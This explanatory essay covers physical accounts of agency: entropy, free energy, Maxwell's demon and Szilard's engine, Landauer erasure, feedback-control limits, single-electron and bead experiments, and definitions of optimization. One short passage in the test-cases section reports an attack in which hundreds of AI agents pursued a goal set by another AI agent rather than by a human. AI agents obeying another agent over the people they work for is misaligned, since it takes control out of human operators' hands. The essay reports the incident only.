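# Thermodynamic and Information-Theoretic Accounts of Agency

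## What would a physical account of agency have to explain?

An agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals. Thermodynamic and information-theoretic accounts of agency propose physical requirements for this in terms of energy, entropy and information rather than beliefs and intentions. They differ over which quantity matters. Candidates include the rate at which a system produces entropy, the energy it absorbs from a driving force, its ability to predict its next input, the number of futures open to it, the work it does to rebuild itself, and the information it needs to survive.

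A physical account of agency has to explain why people attribute goals to some systems and not others. A bacterium swims toward sugar, a thermostat holds a room at 20 °C, and a chess program plays toward checkmate. People readily describe all three by their goals, and the description predicts fairly well what each will do. A candle flame also keeps its shape, melts its own fuel and recovers after a draught, and a hurricane lasts for days while its air and water are completely replaced, but hardly anyone credits either with goals. The same laws of physics hold for all five systems, and the word "goal" appears in none of those laws. The difference lies either in some measurable physical feature of the systems or in the habits of the people describing them.

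### Entropy, free energy and information

A microstate is a complete physical description of a system, including the position and velocity of every particle. A macrostate is a coarser description that many microstates can share. With two dice, the total "seven" is a macrostate with six microstates, and the total "two" has only one. Moving from the detailed description to the broad one is called coarse-graining, and it depends on which variables are chosen. The physicist Carlo Rovelli makes this choice explicit in *The thermodynamic cost of choosing* (2023). He first picks the variables that an observer tracks, and each combination of their values then defines a region in the space of microstates.

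Thermodynamic entropy measures the size of that region:

S = k ln Ω

Here Ω is the number of microstates in the macrostate and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. When heat Q flows slowly into a body at temperature T, the body's entropy rises by Q/T. A gram of ice takes in about 334 joules as it melts at 273 kelvin, so its entropy rises by about 1.2 joules per kelvin.

Shannon entropy measures average uncertainty over any set of states one cares to list, physical or not:

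H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has a Shannon entropy of one bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits. The formulas for Shannon entropy and thermodynamic entropy agree in form when all microstates are equally likely, but Parrondo (2023), in *Thermodynamics of Information*, warns against treating them as the same quantity in general. The Shannon entropy of a complete microscopic description stays constant under the laws of mechanics and grows only when an observer discards detail. When a fair coin is hidden under a cup, there is one bit of uncertainty about which face is up, equivalent to about 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, while the thermal motion of the coin's atoms gives it an entropy of a few joules per kelvin.

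A heat bath is a body so large that its temperature stays the same when heat enters or leaves it, as a room does around a cup of coffee. The second law of thermodynamics is the statement that the entropy of a system and its surroundings together does not fall, apart from small and brief fluctuations. For a system that takes heat Q from a bath at temperature T, this reads

ΔS − Q/T ≥ 0

If coffee at 350 kelvin gives 1,000 joules of heat to a room at 295 kelvin, the coffee's entropy falls by 2.9 joules per kelvin and the room's rises by 3.4. So the entropy of one part of a system can fall as long as the entropy of another part rises by at least as much.

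Free energy, F = E − TS, is the part of a system's energy E that can become work at temperature T. At constant temperature, raising a system's free energy by ΔF takes at least ΔF of work, and a system whose free energy falls can do at most that amount of work. For example, a mole of ideal gas that doubles its volume at 300 kelvin can do about 1,700 joules of work. Its energy does not change, but its entropy S rises, so its free energy falls.

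At equilibrium, every transition happens as often as its reverse, a condition called detailed balance. For example, a molecule with three shapes A, B and C goes through the cycle A–B–C as often as C–B–A when it is at equilibrium. A motor protein that burns chemical fuel steps mostly in one direction, and this imbalance shows that energy is flowing through it.

Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), measures how many bits of uncertainty about one variable are removed by knowing another. A sensor that reports the result of a fair coin flip and is wrong one time in ten provides 0.53 bits of information about the result.

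### Schrödinger and the export of entropy

Living things keep their structure for years, while dead matter of the same composition decays. Schrödinger's *What is Life?* (1944) explained how they do this without violating the second law, and most later accounts start from that explanation. Every process inside an organism produces entropy, so the organism drifts toward maximum entropy, which is death, unless it gets rid of entropy as fast as it makes it. It does this through metabolism, taking in food as highly ordered compounds and releasing it in degraded form. Schrödinger described this as feeding on "negative entropy".

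Other physicists objected to the phrase "negative entropy", and Schrödinger conceded in a later note that for them he would have written about free energy instead. He also accepted the physicist Francis Simon's point that low entropy alone does not make something food, since coal and the oxygen to burn it are highly ordered too, yet nobody can live on coal. Schrödinger added that the heat an organism gives off is essential because it removes surplus entropy from the body. A resting adult gives off roughly 100 watts of heat, which at skin temperature carries away about a third of a joule per kelvin of entropy every second.

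A refrigerator also exports entropy. If its motor uses 100 joules of electrical work to draw 300 joules of heat from an interior at 275 kelvin, its coils release 400 joules into a kitchen at 300 kelvin. The interior loses 1.1 joules per kelvin of entropy and the kitchen gains 1.3. As long as the power stays on, the interior stays cold, when it would otherwise warm up within hours. Schrödinger's observation therefore explains how an organism can stay ordered without breaking any physical law, but it applies equally to refrigerators and flames. Schrödinger was asking about life, not goals, and we cannot tell whether a system has goals from the fact that it exports entropy.

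### Rovelli on memory, intervention and choice

Rovelli has argued in a series of papers that agency depends on an entropy gradient, meaning that entropy was lower in the past and is still rising. His argument covers three things an agent does.

A physical account of agency first has to explain memory. In *Memory and entropy*, Rovelli (2020) describes a room in which heavy balls fly about fast while pendulums hang almost at rest. Now and then a ball hits a pendulum, which swings until friction stops it. Anyone who sees one pendulum swinging can infer a past collision, so the swing is a trace. Three conditions produce such traces: the two systems interact rarely, the balls are hotter than the pendulums (they have more energy per degree of freedom), and the pendulums are slow to settle. Without the temperature difference, pendulums would pass energy to balls as often as balls pass it to pendulums,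 and an observer could infer nothing from a swing. Rovelli derives an upper limit on the stored information that grows with the square of the temperature difference and is zero when the temperatures are equal. He expects that differences of pressure or chemical potential could also produce traces.

Intervention needs the gradient for a related reason. In *How causation is rooted into thermodynamics* (2022), Rovelli considers a stone that falls into a still pond and asks what would have happened without it. If one holds the past fixed, the pond stays calm. The equations of mechanics also allow one to hold the future fixed, with its spreading rings, and work out a past that produces them without a stone. In that past, the rings happen to form from the water's own motion. Only thermodynamics makes that history implausible, which is why interventions change the future and not the past. A stone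 with no more energy than the water's thermal agitation would have no detectable effect.

Choice is the hardest of the three. Rovelli (2020), in *Agency in Physics*, models it as a single macroscopic past that can branch into several macroscopic futures. A hot body A occasionally passes a little heat to one of N cold bodies, and which one receives it depends on microscopic detail that no observer tracks. The event selects one of N alternatives and so generates log₂ N bits. Rovelli holds that a rise in entropy must pay for this information, which gives, apart from numerical factors of order one,

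log₂ N < (t/τ) · C ΔT / (k T_w)

where t is the average time between interactions, τ the time the hot body takes to cool, C its heat capacity, T_w the temperature of the cold bodies and ΔT the temperature difference. With ΔT = 0 there is no choice. In his 2023 paper Rovelli puts a price on the simplest case: a choice between two options at temperature T dissipates at least kT ln 2, about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, because without dissipation nothing would stop the system from fluctuating back.

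The exact amount of dissipation a choice requires is open to doubt. Parrondo notes that one can in principle slide a partition into a box holding a single molecule without using energy. The partition traps the molecule on one side, unpredictably and stably, which looks like a binary choice with no dissipation. Rovelli excludes such cases because, he argues, someone has to slide the partition in, and a theory of agency may not start with an agent already at work: "We cannot assume what we want to understand." The restriction is fair, but it means the figure applies only to closed systems of a certain type.

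Rovelli's definition of choice requires an unpredictable outcome, so it excludes a thermostat. He likewise wrote in an earlier paper that a chess computer's selection of a move produces no entropy in itself, since the rules and the program fix the move. Such machines still need an entropy gradient, because nothing could record or affect anything in a world at uniform equilibrium. A chess computer has to register its opponent's move, which is a trace, and display its own, which is an intervention. The claim that agency requires an entropy gradient therefore holds for every case of interest here, whether through choice or through traces and interventions.

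The gradient is far from enough to explain systems that pursue goals, however. The hot body in Rovelli's model has no sensor, no memory, and no outcome that it brings about more reliably than others, yet he calls its behaviour an example of agency. He also counts a meteorite that strikes the Moon as an "external agent", because people who study the Moon's surface ignore how the meteorite got there. Both uses of the word are legitimate for his purpose, which is to explain why actions have effects in the future.

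### The test cases

Eight systems will serve to test the proposals for what that something is.

| System | What happens physically | What makes it a useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Crystal | Forms as a liquid cools and gives off heat; then persists near equilibrium | Order that needs no continuing supply of energy |
| Candle flame | Burns wax vapour; its heat melts more wax and draws in air | Maintains its own fuel supply |
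| Bénard cell | A thin layer of liquid over a hot plate turns over in regular cells once the temperature difference is large enough | A pattern that appears without a designer and disappears with the heating |
| Hurricane | Carries heat from warm ocean to cold upper air for days | Large, long-lived and mobile |
| Thermostat | Turns on a heater when the room is too cold | Corrects disturbances, but a person chose the set point |
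| Bacterium | Senses chemical gradients and swims toward food | The natural case with the strongest claim to goals of its own |
| Chess program | Searches possible moves and selects one | The goal is in the software, while the energy flows through the hardware |
| Language-model agent | A language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser | Carries out long tasks whose goals arrive as text |

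The last row is the newest. Levine (2026) writes in *Math for AI safety* that early chatbots answered a prompt and stopped, whereas their successors browse the web, write and run code, and complete whole projects. He cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, in which hundreds of AI agents worked toward a goal that another AI agent, rather than a human, had given them. We can therefore no longer safely assume that every goal found in software is its operator's.

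### Three demands on a criterion

A usable criterion has to be measurable. Levine asks for definitions of goal and belief precise enough to measure in an AI system. He points out that we can already measure something related, the "time horizon", which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a system completes about half the time. It had reached about sixteen hours for software tasks by May 2026. But the time horizon measures what agents achieve and doesn't define what a goal is, so a criterion needs to be more than measurable. Physical measures also require choices. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, list three for their measure: where to draw the boundary between system and environment, what timescale to observe, and what initial distribution of states to start from.

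A physical account of agency also has to distinguish agents from other things that persist. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, observe that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell all display stable or recurrent behaviour, and that a definition which admits all four is no longer useful. For them, the important difference is that a cell's own organisation generates its standard of success, whereas a user imposes the thermostat's. Levine suggests a behavioural test instead. If someone connects a thermostat's output to an air conditioner in place of the heater, it will cool the room it was meant to warm, and cool it harder as the room gets colder. A system that kept succeeding after such rewirings would need some model of which mechanism does what. This test is severe, though, because a bacterium could fail it too. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention a hypothetical mutant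 bacterium that senses food and swims away from it, and such a bacterium could no more correct itself than the thermostat could. Whether a thermostat is an agent is also disputed, and *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) notes that some approaches in artificial intelligence count even thermostats as agents. A criterion may therefore include or exclude the thermostat, provided it gives a physical reason, but it fails if it groups the hurricane with the bacterium.

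Finally, a criterion must not assume the goals that it is supposed to explain. This is hard to avoid because goals are so easy to assign. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, point out that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 °C perfectly fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 °C", and that a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill. Any behaviour is optimal for a system that values all outcomes equally. For the same reason, Kolchinsky and Wolpert object to theories that begin with a utility function, because the goal then has meaning for the scientist who wrote it down but not for the system.

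Abel and colleagues conclude that agency can never be a property of a system alone, because any judgment of agency depends on a prior choice of boundary, of causal variables, of what counts as a meaningful goal and of what counts as adaptation. If they are right, the demand not to assume goals can be met only in part. But a physical quantity can depend on such choices and still be useful. Entropy depends on which variables define the macrostates, and engineers measure it routinely, because a wrong choice soon shows up as heat or work that the calculation did not predict. A criterion of agency will need a similar outside check on the choices behind it.

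## How much work can information buy?

The thermostat, the bacterium and the chess program all take in information and act on it. Physicists can calculate the most work that a given amount of information makes available, and the least work needed to acquire and then erase it. They have tested these limits in experiments on single particles and single electrons.

### Maxwell's demon and Szilard's engine

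James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being that watches the molecules of a gas in two chambers at the same temperature. It opens a small door between them so that fast molecules collect on one side and slow ones on the other. One chamber heats up and the other cools down, and an engine could run on the temperature difference, although the being has done no work on the gas. In an 1870 letter quoted in *Thermodynamics and efficiency of an autonomous on-chip Maxwell's demon* (2015), Maxwell wrote that this could happen "only by the intelligent action of a mere guiding agent". Lord Kelvin later called the being Maxwell's demon. The demon seems to break the second law, because the entropy of the gas falls and no other entropy visibly rises.

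In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the problem to a single molecule in a box whose walls have temperature T. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the box and checks which half holds the molecule. It then ties a weight to the partition so that the weight rises as the molecule's collisions push the partition into the empty half. When the partition reaches the end of the box, the demon removes it and starts over.

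A gas of one molecule in a volume V exerts an average pressure of kT/V. If it expands slowly from half the box to the whole box, it does work

W = ∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2

Rovelli gives the same amount of energy, 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin, as the least dissipation for a choice between two options. The molecule ends the cycle with the energy it started with, so all the work came from heat in the walls. The walls lost k ln 2 of entropy. If entropy had not risen elsewhere, the demon could repeat the cycle indefinitely, and a ship could power itself by cooling the sea.

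Szilard concluded that the measurement must produce the missing entropy, as *Information Thermodynamics* (2011) recounts. In 1951 Léon Brillouin supported this view with a model in which the demon must do work to see the molecule.

### Where the entropy goes

In 1961, Rolf Landauer attributed the unavoidable release of heat to a different step, erasing memory. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever it held before. This is logically irreversible, meaning that no one can work out the old value from the new one. If 0 and 1 were equally likely, erasure turns two possible states into one, and the memory's entropy falls by k ln 2. The entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much, so the memory must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, a minimum known as the Landauer limit.

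*Temperature as Joules per Bit* (2024) points out that even if erasure requires work, measurement might require work as well. Charles Bennett addressed this possibility in 1982 by describing a demon that measures without doing any work. The demon copies the molecule's position into a blank memory. The copying is reversible, because the demon could use the molecule's position to blank the memory again. After the expansion it no longer can, because the molecule can be anywhere in the box while the memory still holds "left" or "right". To begin a new cycle, the demon has to erase a bit, which takes at least as much work as the engine has just produced.

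The table shows the entropy through one ideal cycle, in units of k ln 2, for an observer who does not read the demon's memory. Entropy is zero for a molecule on a known side of the box, and the walls' entropy is measured relative to its initial value.

| Stage | Molecule and memory together | Walls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition in place, memory blank | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After the measurement | 1 | 0 | 1 |
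| After the expansion | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| After the erasure | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The measurement adds no entropy because the memory always matches the molecule's position, so there are still only two possibilities, left-left and right-right. The expansion removes this correlation, and the entropy that leaves the walls reappears as a random bit in the memory. A demon with a large stock of blank memory could put off erasure for many cycles, but it would be using up that memory as a kind of fuel. *The Minimal Work Cost of Information Processing* (2012) also concludes that writing a measurement into a blank memory takes no work, whereas preparing the blank memory does.

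### The Sagawa–Ueda relations

Szilard's engine is a single idealised device with a perfect measurement. Sagawa and Ueda (2007), in *Second Law of Thermodynamics with Discrete Quantum Feedback Control*, derived a limit for any system at temperature T that a controller measures once and then acts on:

W_ext ≤ −ΔF + kT·I

Here W_ext is the average work extracted, ΔF is the change in the system's free energy, and I is the mutual information between the system and the measurement result. I is in nats, and one bit is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. Without a measurement, I is zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary second law.

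The classical version follows from F = E − TS. A measurement that does not disturb the system leaves its energy E unchanged but narrows down its possible states, so its entropy S given the result is lower by kI on average. The free energy available to the controller therefore rises by kT·I. The ordinary second law applies to the controller's actions after each result, and averaging over the results gives the formula. The controller reaches the limit only if it works slowly and brings the system to the same final state whatever the result was. If the final state still depends on the result, the controller has not used all its information.

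The other side of the account is what the demon itself must pay. Sagawa and Ueda (2008), in *Minimal Energy Cost of Thermodynamic Information Processing*, found separate limits for measurement and erasure:

W_meas ≥ ΔF_M − kT(H − I)

W_eras ≥ kT·H − ΔF_M

H is the Shannon entropy of the results, again in nats, and ΔF_M is the average change in the memory's free energy when it records a result. Either cost can be zero or even negative, but when one adds the two lines, H and ΔF_M cancel:

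W_meas + W_eras ≥ kT·I

Their example is a memory made of a molecule in a box with an off-centre partition. The "0" compartment takes up four fifths of the box and the "1" compartment takes up the rest. To erase the bit, the demon first slides the partition to the middle, which yields 0.22 kT of work on average. It then removes the partition and compresses the molecule back into the "0" compartment, which requires 0.22 kT, so erasure takes no net work on average. Recording a "1" requires kT ln 4 of work to squeeze the molecule into the smaller compartment. Since half the results are "1", measurement requires kT ln 2 on average. Szilard's view that measurement requires the work is therefore right for this memory, while Landauer's view that erasure requires it is right for a symmetric one. In both cases, measurement and erasure together require at least as much work as the demon can gain from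 its information, kT·I, so the second law holds for the demon and the gas together.

Physicists have since removed several restrictions. *Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics of Feedback Control* (Sagawa and Ueda, 2011) covers repeated measurements and several heat baths, and *The Second Law of Thermodynamics and Quantum Feedback Control* (Jacobs, 2009) covers continuous feedback. Repeated measurements and continuous feedback matter for agents, which seldom measure only once. The early quantum proofs also assumed that the feedback step is perfectly reversible, but *Universal validity of the second law of information thermodynamics* (2023) obtains its work limits without that assumption.

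*Information erasure without an energy cost* (2010) argues that erasure need not use any energy. In that proposal, the demon uses angular momentum instead, passing the memory's entropy to a collection of spins whose orientations all have the same energy. The argument weakens the claim that every erased bit must produce heat. The demon still does not destroy entropy, because the spins become disordered and it would need fresh ones for the next cycle.

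### An equality for single runs

The inequalities concern averages. In a small system the work varies from run to run, and in some runs it is less than the free energy gained. For a system that starts in equilibrium and follows a fixed procedure, Christopher Jarzynski showed in 1997 that these variations obey an exact rule,

⟨exp(−(W − ΔF)/kT)⟩ = 1

where W is the work done on the system in one run and the brackets mean an average over many runs. Sagawa and Ueda (2009), in *Generalized Jarzynski Equality under Nonequilibrium Feedback Control*, extended the rule to procedures that depend on a measurement:

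⟨exp(−(W − ΔF)/kT − I)⟩ = 1

I is now the information gained in that particular run, ln[P(y|x)/P(y)], where x is the true state and y the result. The proof relies on the procedure being fixed once y is known. The factor exp(−(W − ΔF)/kT) then converts the probability of each path into that of the reversed path under the reversed procedure, and the factor exp(−I) replaces P(y|x) with P(y). The average becomes a sum over all the probabilities of the reversed paths, which is 1. The limit on average work follows because the average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average. In Szilard's engine, W is −kT ln 2 and I is ln 2 in every run, so the exponent is always zero.

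Without the information term, the average equals a number γ, which measures how well the controller uses what it has learned. γ is 1 when there is no feedback and 2 for Szilard's engine. Experimenters can find γ separately by running each procedure backwards and counting how often the original result recurs, so they can test the theory even when the information is hard to measure.

### A demon that errs one time in ten

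Suppose that Szilard's demon misreads the molecule's position in 10% of cycles. Its measurement provides the 0.53 bits, or 0.37 nats, calculated earlier for a sensor of this kind. At 300 kelvin the most work it can extract is

kT × 0.37 ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ joules

per cycle, about half of what a perfect demon gets.

The original procedure would be disastrous here. A demon that pushed the partition all the way to the wall would, one time in ten, be trying to crush the molecule into zero volume. The best procedure is to stop when the supposedly occupied side makes up 90% of the box. If the reading was correct, the molecule has expanded from 50% of the box to 90% and has done kT ln 1.8, or 0.59 kT, of work. If the reading was wrong, the demon has compressed it from 50% to 10% at a cost of kT ln 5, or 1.61 kT. The average gain is

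0.9 × 0.59 kT − 0.1 × 1.61 kT = 0.37 kT

which is exactly the limit. The demon can then remove the partition without waste, since the molecule is on the larger side 90% of the time and would be there 90% of the time without a partition. To reach the limit, a controller must therefore know how reliable its own sensor is, or at least behave as if it did.

### Engines that run on information

Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues built the first engine of Szilard's kind, described in *Information heat engine* (2010). They pinned a pair of joined plastic beads, each 287 nanometres across, to a glass surface in liquid so the pair could rotate but not drift away. Electric fields gave the beads a set of preferred angles and applied a constant torque, so their energy resembled a spiral staircase that rose by 1.1 kT per turn. Thermal motion made the beads hop in both directions, more often down than up.

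Every 44 milliseconds, a camera and a computer measured the angle. If the beads were in a chosen region on the way up, the computer shifted the staircase so that they tended to settle on the next higher step. With a delay of 1.1 milliseconds between measurement and shift, the beads climbed steadily. They were in the chosen region in 5.9% of cycles, so each measurement carried 0.22 nats of information. The beads gained 0.062 kT more free energy per cycle than the work done on them, which is 28% of the limit. The version of the extended Jarzynski equality with γ held over a broad range of delays.

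Koski, Maisi and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental realization of a Szilard engine with a single electron*, came much closer to the limit. Their box was a pair of tiny metal islands at about 0.1 kelvin, with one extra electron that could tunnel between them. A nearby transistor detected which island held the electron. A quick change in a gate voltage then made that island lower in energy than the other, which trapped the electron. The voltage slowly returned to its starting value while the electron took up heat from the metal. Over 2,944 cycles the engine extracted an average of 0.75 kT ln 2 of work per cycle, and about 0.9 kT ln 2 in the cycles where the feedback was correct. Without the measurement, the same voltage changes would have required about 1.55 kT ln 2 of work per cycle.

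In a companion experiment, Koski, Maisi and colleagues deliberately made the detector less accurate by filtering less noise out of its signal, which raised the error rate from 2% to as much as 13% (*Experimental study of mutual information in a Maxwell Demon*, 2014). The extracted work fell as the errors increased, and the extended Jarzynski equality with the information term held within the accuracy of the measurement, which *Thermodynamics in Single-Electron Circuits and Superconducting Qubits* (2018) gives as 8%. This is the most direct evidence that mutual information belongs in the formula, because the experiment varied the information while keeping the procedure the same.

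### Tests of the erasure cost

The reverse experiment measures the heat released by erasing a bit. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, give the full account of a test first published in 2012. A laser held a glass bead, about 2 micrometres across, in water at one of two neighbouring spots. The left spot represented 0 and the right represented 1. At full laser power, the bead would have stayed in one spot for about 3,000 seconds. To erase the bit, the experimenters lowered the barrier between the spots, moved the liquid so that its drag pushed the bead to the left, and raised the barrier again. They calculated the heat from the bead's recorded path because the amount was too small for a thermometer to register.

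The heat fell as the erasure became slower, roughly in proportion to 1/τ, where τ is the duration of the push. A fit to the data gives about 1.5 kT for a 10-second push and 0.72 kT in the limit of infinitely slow erasure, where the theoretical value is 0.69 kT. The Landauer limit applies to the average heat over many runs. Individual runs often fell below it, and some even absorbed heat, as *Memory erasure in small systems* (2008) had predicted.

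The agreement is less exact than it looks. The reported averages include only runs in which the bead ended on the correct side, and Bérut and colleagues estimated the heat from lowering and raising the barrier by simulation instead of measuring it. They give this heat as 0.7 kT and as "only 10 %" of the limit, but these figures cannot both be right. A value of 0.07 kT would fit the percentage without affecting the conclusion.

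Later tests have addressed some of the first experiment's limitations. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) treats that experiment as a case of partial erasure and uses a trap in which electronics track a particle and push it as a chosen energy landscape would. In a similar trap with two unequal wells, experimenters erased a bit for less than kT ln 2, as the example of the off-centre partition predicts, according to the review *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025). *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment that moved charge through a resistor without erasing any information and dissipated far less than kT ln 2. This supports Landauer's claim that the required dissipation comes from erasing information and not from handling it as such. The 2025 review also describes a test on a single atom, and *Stochastic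 and quantum autonomous information machine* (2026) cites 2025 work by Eisert and colleagues that extends the tests to quantum systems of many particles.

### Controllers without purposes

These results set exact limits on anything that measures and acts, whether a cell, a machine or a person. The limits have almost no practical effect on everyday devices. A thermostat that erased one bit per second would have to dissipate at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ watts, while its heater might use 1,000 watts. Present-day computers also use far more energy than the limit requires. The limits matter more for molecular machinery. A cell gets about 20 kT from splitting one molecule of ATP, its main fuel, which is enough to erase at most about 30 bits.

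However, none of the formulas contains a goal. A second demon could make the same measurement as Szilard's and then always push the partition toward the molecule. It would have just as much information, but it would turn work into heat instead of heat into work. When the delay was long in the experiment of Toyabe and colleagues, the computer still measured and responded, but the beads moved down the staircase. Extracting work could be called a demon's goal, but not a thermostat's or a bacterium's, since they spend energy on what they do. The inequality limits what they can achieve with their information but doesn't explain why reaching 20 °C or finding food should count as success.

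The controller also doesn't need to resemble an agent. Toyabe's demon was a computer, but *On-chip Maxwell's demon as an information-powered refrigerator* (2015) describes one that is just a second small circuit beside the one being cooled, with no program and no record for anyone to read. Whenever an electron enters or leaves the first circuit, an electron in the second tunnels in response, and its charge means that the first electron must gain energy to make its next move. The first circuit cools measurably, and the second heats up in step with the information that passes between them.

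A mechanical ratchet can do the same job as a demon. Richard Feynman analysed a toothed wheel with a spring-loaded catch, or pawl, that lets the wheel turn forward and blocks it from turning back. Molecules strike vanes on the wheel's axle and jostle it both ways, and the pawl seems to select the forward turns. If everything is at one temperature, the pawl jitters too and lets the wheel slip back as often as it advances. If the pawl is colder than the vanes, the wheel turns forward and can lift a weight. The pawl's position depends on the wheel's and affects where the wheel goes next, which is all the theory requires of measurement and feedback.

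Flames also meet this requirement. The pool of melted wax around a candle's wick depends on how hot the flame has been burning, so it carries information about the flame. It also affects how the flame burns next. A physicist can draw a boundary between the wax and the flame and calculate the mutual information across it, just as for a thermostat and a room.

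## Do optimizers reduce entropy?

An optimizer brings its surroundings into a small set of target states from many starting states. A thermostat, for example, brings a room to 20 °C whether it started at 5 °C or at 15 °C. An observer may be very unsure which state the surroundings are in before the optimizer acts, but can be nearly certain afterwards. Shannon entropy measures this kind of uncertainty, so some writers on AI describe optimization as a reduction of entropy. Daniel C, who works on the thermodynamics of computation, gives the example of building a house: the materials may start out scattered in many ways, but they end up in the arrangement on the architect's plan. If the description is right, an observer might detect an optimizer by measuring entropy, without knowing its goal in advance, which can't be done using the limits on feedback.

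### A deck of cards

A shuffled deck of 52 cards can be in any of 52! orders, about 8 × 10⁶⁷. If all are equally likely, the deck has a Shannon entropy of log₂(52!), or about 226 bits. Sorting the deck leaves only one possible order, so it removes all 226 bits.

Sorting a deck of cards removes 226 bits of entropy, or about 2 × 10⁻²¹ joules per kelvin of thermodynamic entropy at k ln 2 per bit. If the deck weighs 100 grams and warms by a thousandth of a degree in the sorter's hands, its entropy rises by about 5 × 10⁻⁴ joules per kelvin, about 10¹⁷ times as much as sorting removed. The sorter's body heat also adds about 40 joules per kelvin to the room's entropy in two minutes.

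The deck therefore becomes more orderly while its thermodynamic entropy rises. Shannon entropy here measures the number of possible card orders, and the order of the cards barely affects the number of possible molecular arrangements, which determines thermodynamic entropy. The Landauer limit links the two, but for 226 bits at 300 kelvin it is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules of heat, far too little to notice.

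The Shannon figure also depends on the coarse-graining, that is, on which differences the observer counts. A shuffled deck has 49 bits of entropy if only color counts, 95 if only suit counts, 226 if the exact order of the cards counts, and 278 if each card may also lie face up or face down. The same sorting therefore removes a different number of bits in each case.

*The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition*, a 2008 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, shows the same dependence in physics with a small model of a refrigerator. System X has eight possible states and system Y has four. At first X is known to be in state 1 and Y could be in any of its states, so their entropies are 0 and 2 bits. The laws of the model then move Y into state 1 and X into state 2, 4, 6 or 8, depending on where Y began. Y's entropy falls to 0 and X's rises to 2 bits. An observer who notes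 only that X has left state 1 must allow for seven states, or 2.8 bits, and will conclude that total entropy has risen. The extra 0.8 bits come entirely from ignoring that X can be in only four of those seven states. The essay is about how minds gain knowledge, and it does not define optimization.

### Preferences and robustness

Yudkowsky's definition of optimization is in a later essay and depends on preferences. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, ranks the possible outcomes by how much the optimizer prefers them and counts those that rank at least as high as what actually happened:

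optimization power = log₂(all possible outcomes / outcomes ranked at least as high)

Someone who wants a deck in perfect order and gets it has exerted 226 bits of optimization power. If they want only the ace of spades on top, getting it there counts as log₂ 52, or 5.7 bits, even if the rest of the deck is sorted too. If a helper instead puts every deck into one fixed order with that ace at the bottom, the entropy of the deck falls by 226 bits, but the optimization power is zero, because every possible outcome is at least as good for someone who wants the ace on top.

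Yudkowsky calls his quantity negative entropy relative to a preference ordering and contrasts it with thermodynamic entropy. His example is a switch that decides whether the world is saved. Forcing the switch into the right position requires getting rid of one bit of entropy, perhaps as a photon of waste heat. Total physical entropy has not fallen, but the world has improved for anyone who cares about the switch, because nobody minds what happens to the photon.

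The measure needs a preference ordering, so it cannot be used by itself to find a system's goals. Yudkowsky argues that an observer should attribute a goal to a system only if doing so shortens the overall description of what it does. Attributing a wish for heads to a coin that always lands heads fails this test, because "it always lands heads" is just as short. He accepts that this depends on the observer, since a mind that could track every neuron in a human brain might not need to attribute goals to humans. In the discussion below the essay, a reader objected that the measure ignores the number of attempts. A program that tries a million random outcomes and keeps the best will typically reach about 20 bits without any skill.

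*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move into a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. The definition relies on neither entropy nor preferences. Flint applies it to whole systems, such as builders together with their materials, without singling out a part that does the optimizing. A growing tree qualifies, as does a program that approximates a square root step by step, since the program still converges if someone overwrites its current estimate. Moving billiard balls do not qualify, because nudging one ball changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap, a test case proposed by Daniel Filan, also fails because it keeps water in but does not bring back water that has escaped.

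Convergence of this kind exists only in a coarse description. Daniel C points out that the laws of mechanics are reversible, so two different microstates of a closed system can never turn into the same one. When a ball settles at the bottom of a valley, information about where it started remains in the thermal motion of the ball and the ground. Flint's definition refers to a closed system, and his ball converges only because he tracks its position and ignores the heat. The size of the basin also depends on the description. Adding variables that the system always resets to zero can make the basin arbitrarily large without changing what the system does.

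Flint counts a ball in a valley as an optimizing system, but a weak one. A wall across the slope would stop the ball, whereas a robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over. The robot, unlike the ball, can also be given a new target by changing a few bits in its memory. Neither difference necessarily changes the entropy, since the ball ends up in the same place with or without the robot.

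### Entropy without goals and goals without entropy

One gram of water loses about 10²³ bits of entropy as it freezes, but it isn't pursuing a goal. If optimization were simply the removal of entropy, freezing water would be a far stronger optimizer than any card player. Flint's definition does not clearly exclude freezing water either, because water in a freezer turns to ice from almost any starting arrangement and still does so after a stir. *Defining optimization* treats this as a general difficulty, since most definitions admit any system that settles into a stable state, including very simple ones that nobody finds interesting.

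People also raise entropy on purpose. A dealer who shuffles a new deck takes it from one known order to 52! possible orders, which adds 226 bits of entropy. A potter has to heat clay to harden it, and heating ten kilograms to 1,000 °C raises its thermodynamic entropy by roughly 15,000 joules per kelvin.

One can defend the link between goals and entropy by choosing different variables. The potter starts with soft clay of varying dampness and ends with hard pots, so the entropy of the clay's hardness falls. The dealer's deck always ends up in the macrostate "well shuffled", whatever its initial order. However, anyone who defends the link this way has chosen the variables by asking what the potter and the dealer wanted, and so cannot then use the entropy to discover it.

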